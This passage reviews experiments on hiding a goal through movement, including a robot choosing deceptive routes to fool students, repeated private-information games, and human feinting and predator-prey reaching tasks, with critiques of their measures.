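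Participants can learn over repeated trials. Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2019), in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, showed 60 students 20 simulated robot movements each. The robot chose among exaggerated, switching, ambiguous and direct routes, sometimes with a last-moment turn to the other target. For half the students, it chose each type with equal probability every time, while for the others it was less likely to choose recently used types. Students moved a slider towards the target they expected, and the researchers measured the slider's average distance from the real target.

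The two methods did about equally well for the first four movements. Ayub and colleagues report that avoiding recent routes deceived people significantly more from the fifth movement on. The size of the advantage is hard to judge because the table they cite for this only compares average errors with a reference value of 0.5, which is also the score for leaving the slider in the middle.

They attribute the result partly to the adaptive method's higher entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Over 20 movements, its entropy was 1.98 out of a possible 2, compared with 1.79 for independent draws. But they calculated entropy from how often each type of route appeared, which doesn't measure how predictable the next route is. A fixed rotation through the four types would score 2 and be completely predictable. Avoiding repeats may work well on people who don't know the rule, but an observer who knows it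 can bet against a repeat.

### People on both sides

There seems to be no published experiment in which people play the full route game, where one person travels to a secret goal and another guards against them. The closest studies each leave out part of the game.

Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, had people play repeated zero-sum games, without routes, in which one side had private information and could reveal it by using it. As the theory predicts, the information never had negative value, and its value fell as the number of repetitions grew. However, people couldn't completely ignore their information when that was the best strategy. The working paper reports that the information's value matched the theory in most cases, while the published version reports more cautiously that it didn't always match.

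If people choose routes the same way, they will probably go straight to their goal too often. If a goal-1 planner on the second graph went via A half the time instead of two thirds of the time, the average cost against an observer that knew this would rise from 5.0 to 5.1.

Reaching experiments do include movement. In Vaziri-Pashkam, Cormiea and Nakayama's *Predicting Actions Before They Occur*, one person, the attacker, had to tap one of two targets on a transparent screen, and an opponent on the other side had to tap the same target as quickly as possible. The opponent reacted much faster to a person than to a dot making the same movement. *Early warning signals in motion inference* reports that, in similar games, statistical signs of the attacker's move appear about 130 milliseconds before visible motion. A planner with a body may therefore reveal its next move before making it, which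 the graph models don't allow for. In *Predicting Actions of a Feinting Opponent*, Filina and Vaziri-Pashkam (2026) designed a version of the task to study how people predict movements when their opponent may feint.

In *Rapid decision-making during competitive human-human sensorimotor interactions*, two people moved cursors that both could see. The "predator" tried to reach the same target as the "prey", and the prey tried to reach a different one. They had between 500 and 1,500 milliseconds to do this. With more time, their early movements revealed less about where they would finish, and they did better when they delayed their last change of direction. But both could change their target during play, so the game doesn't test how well people hide a goal they have to reach.
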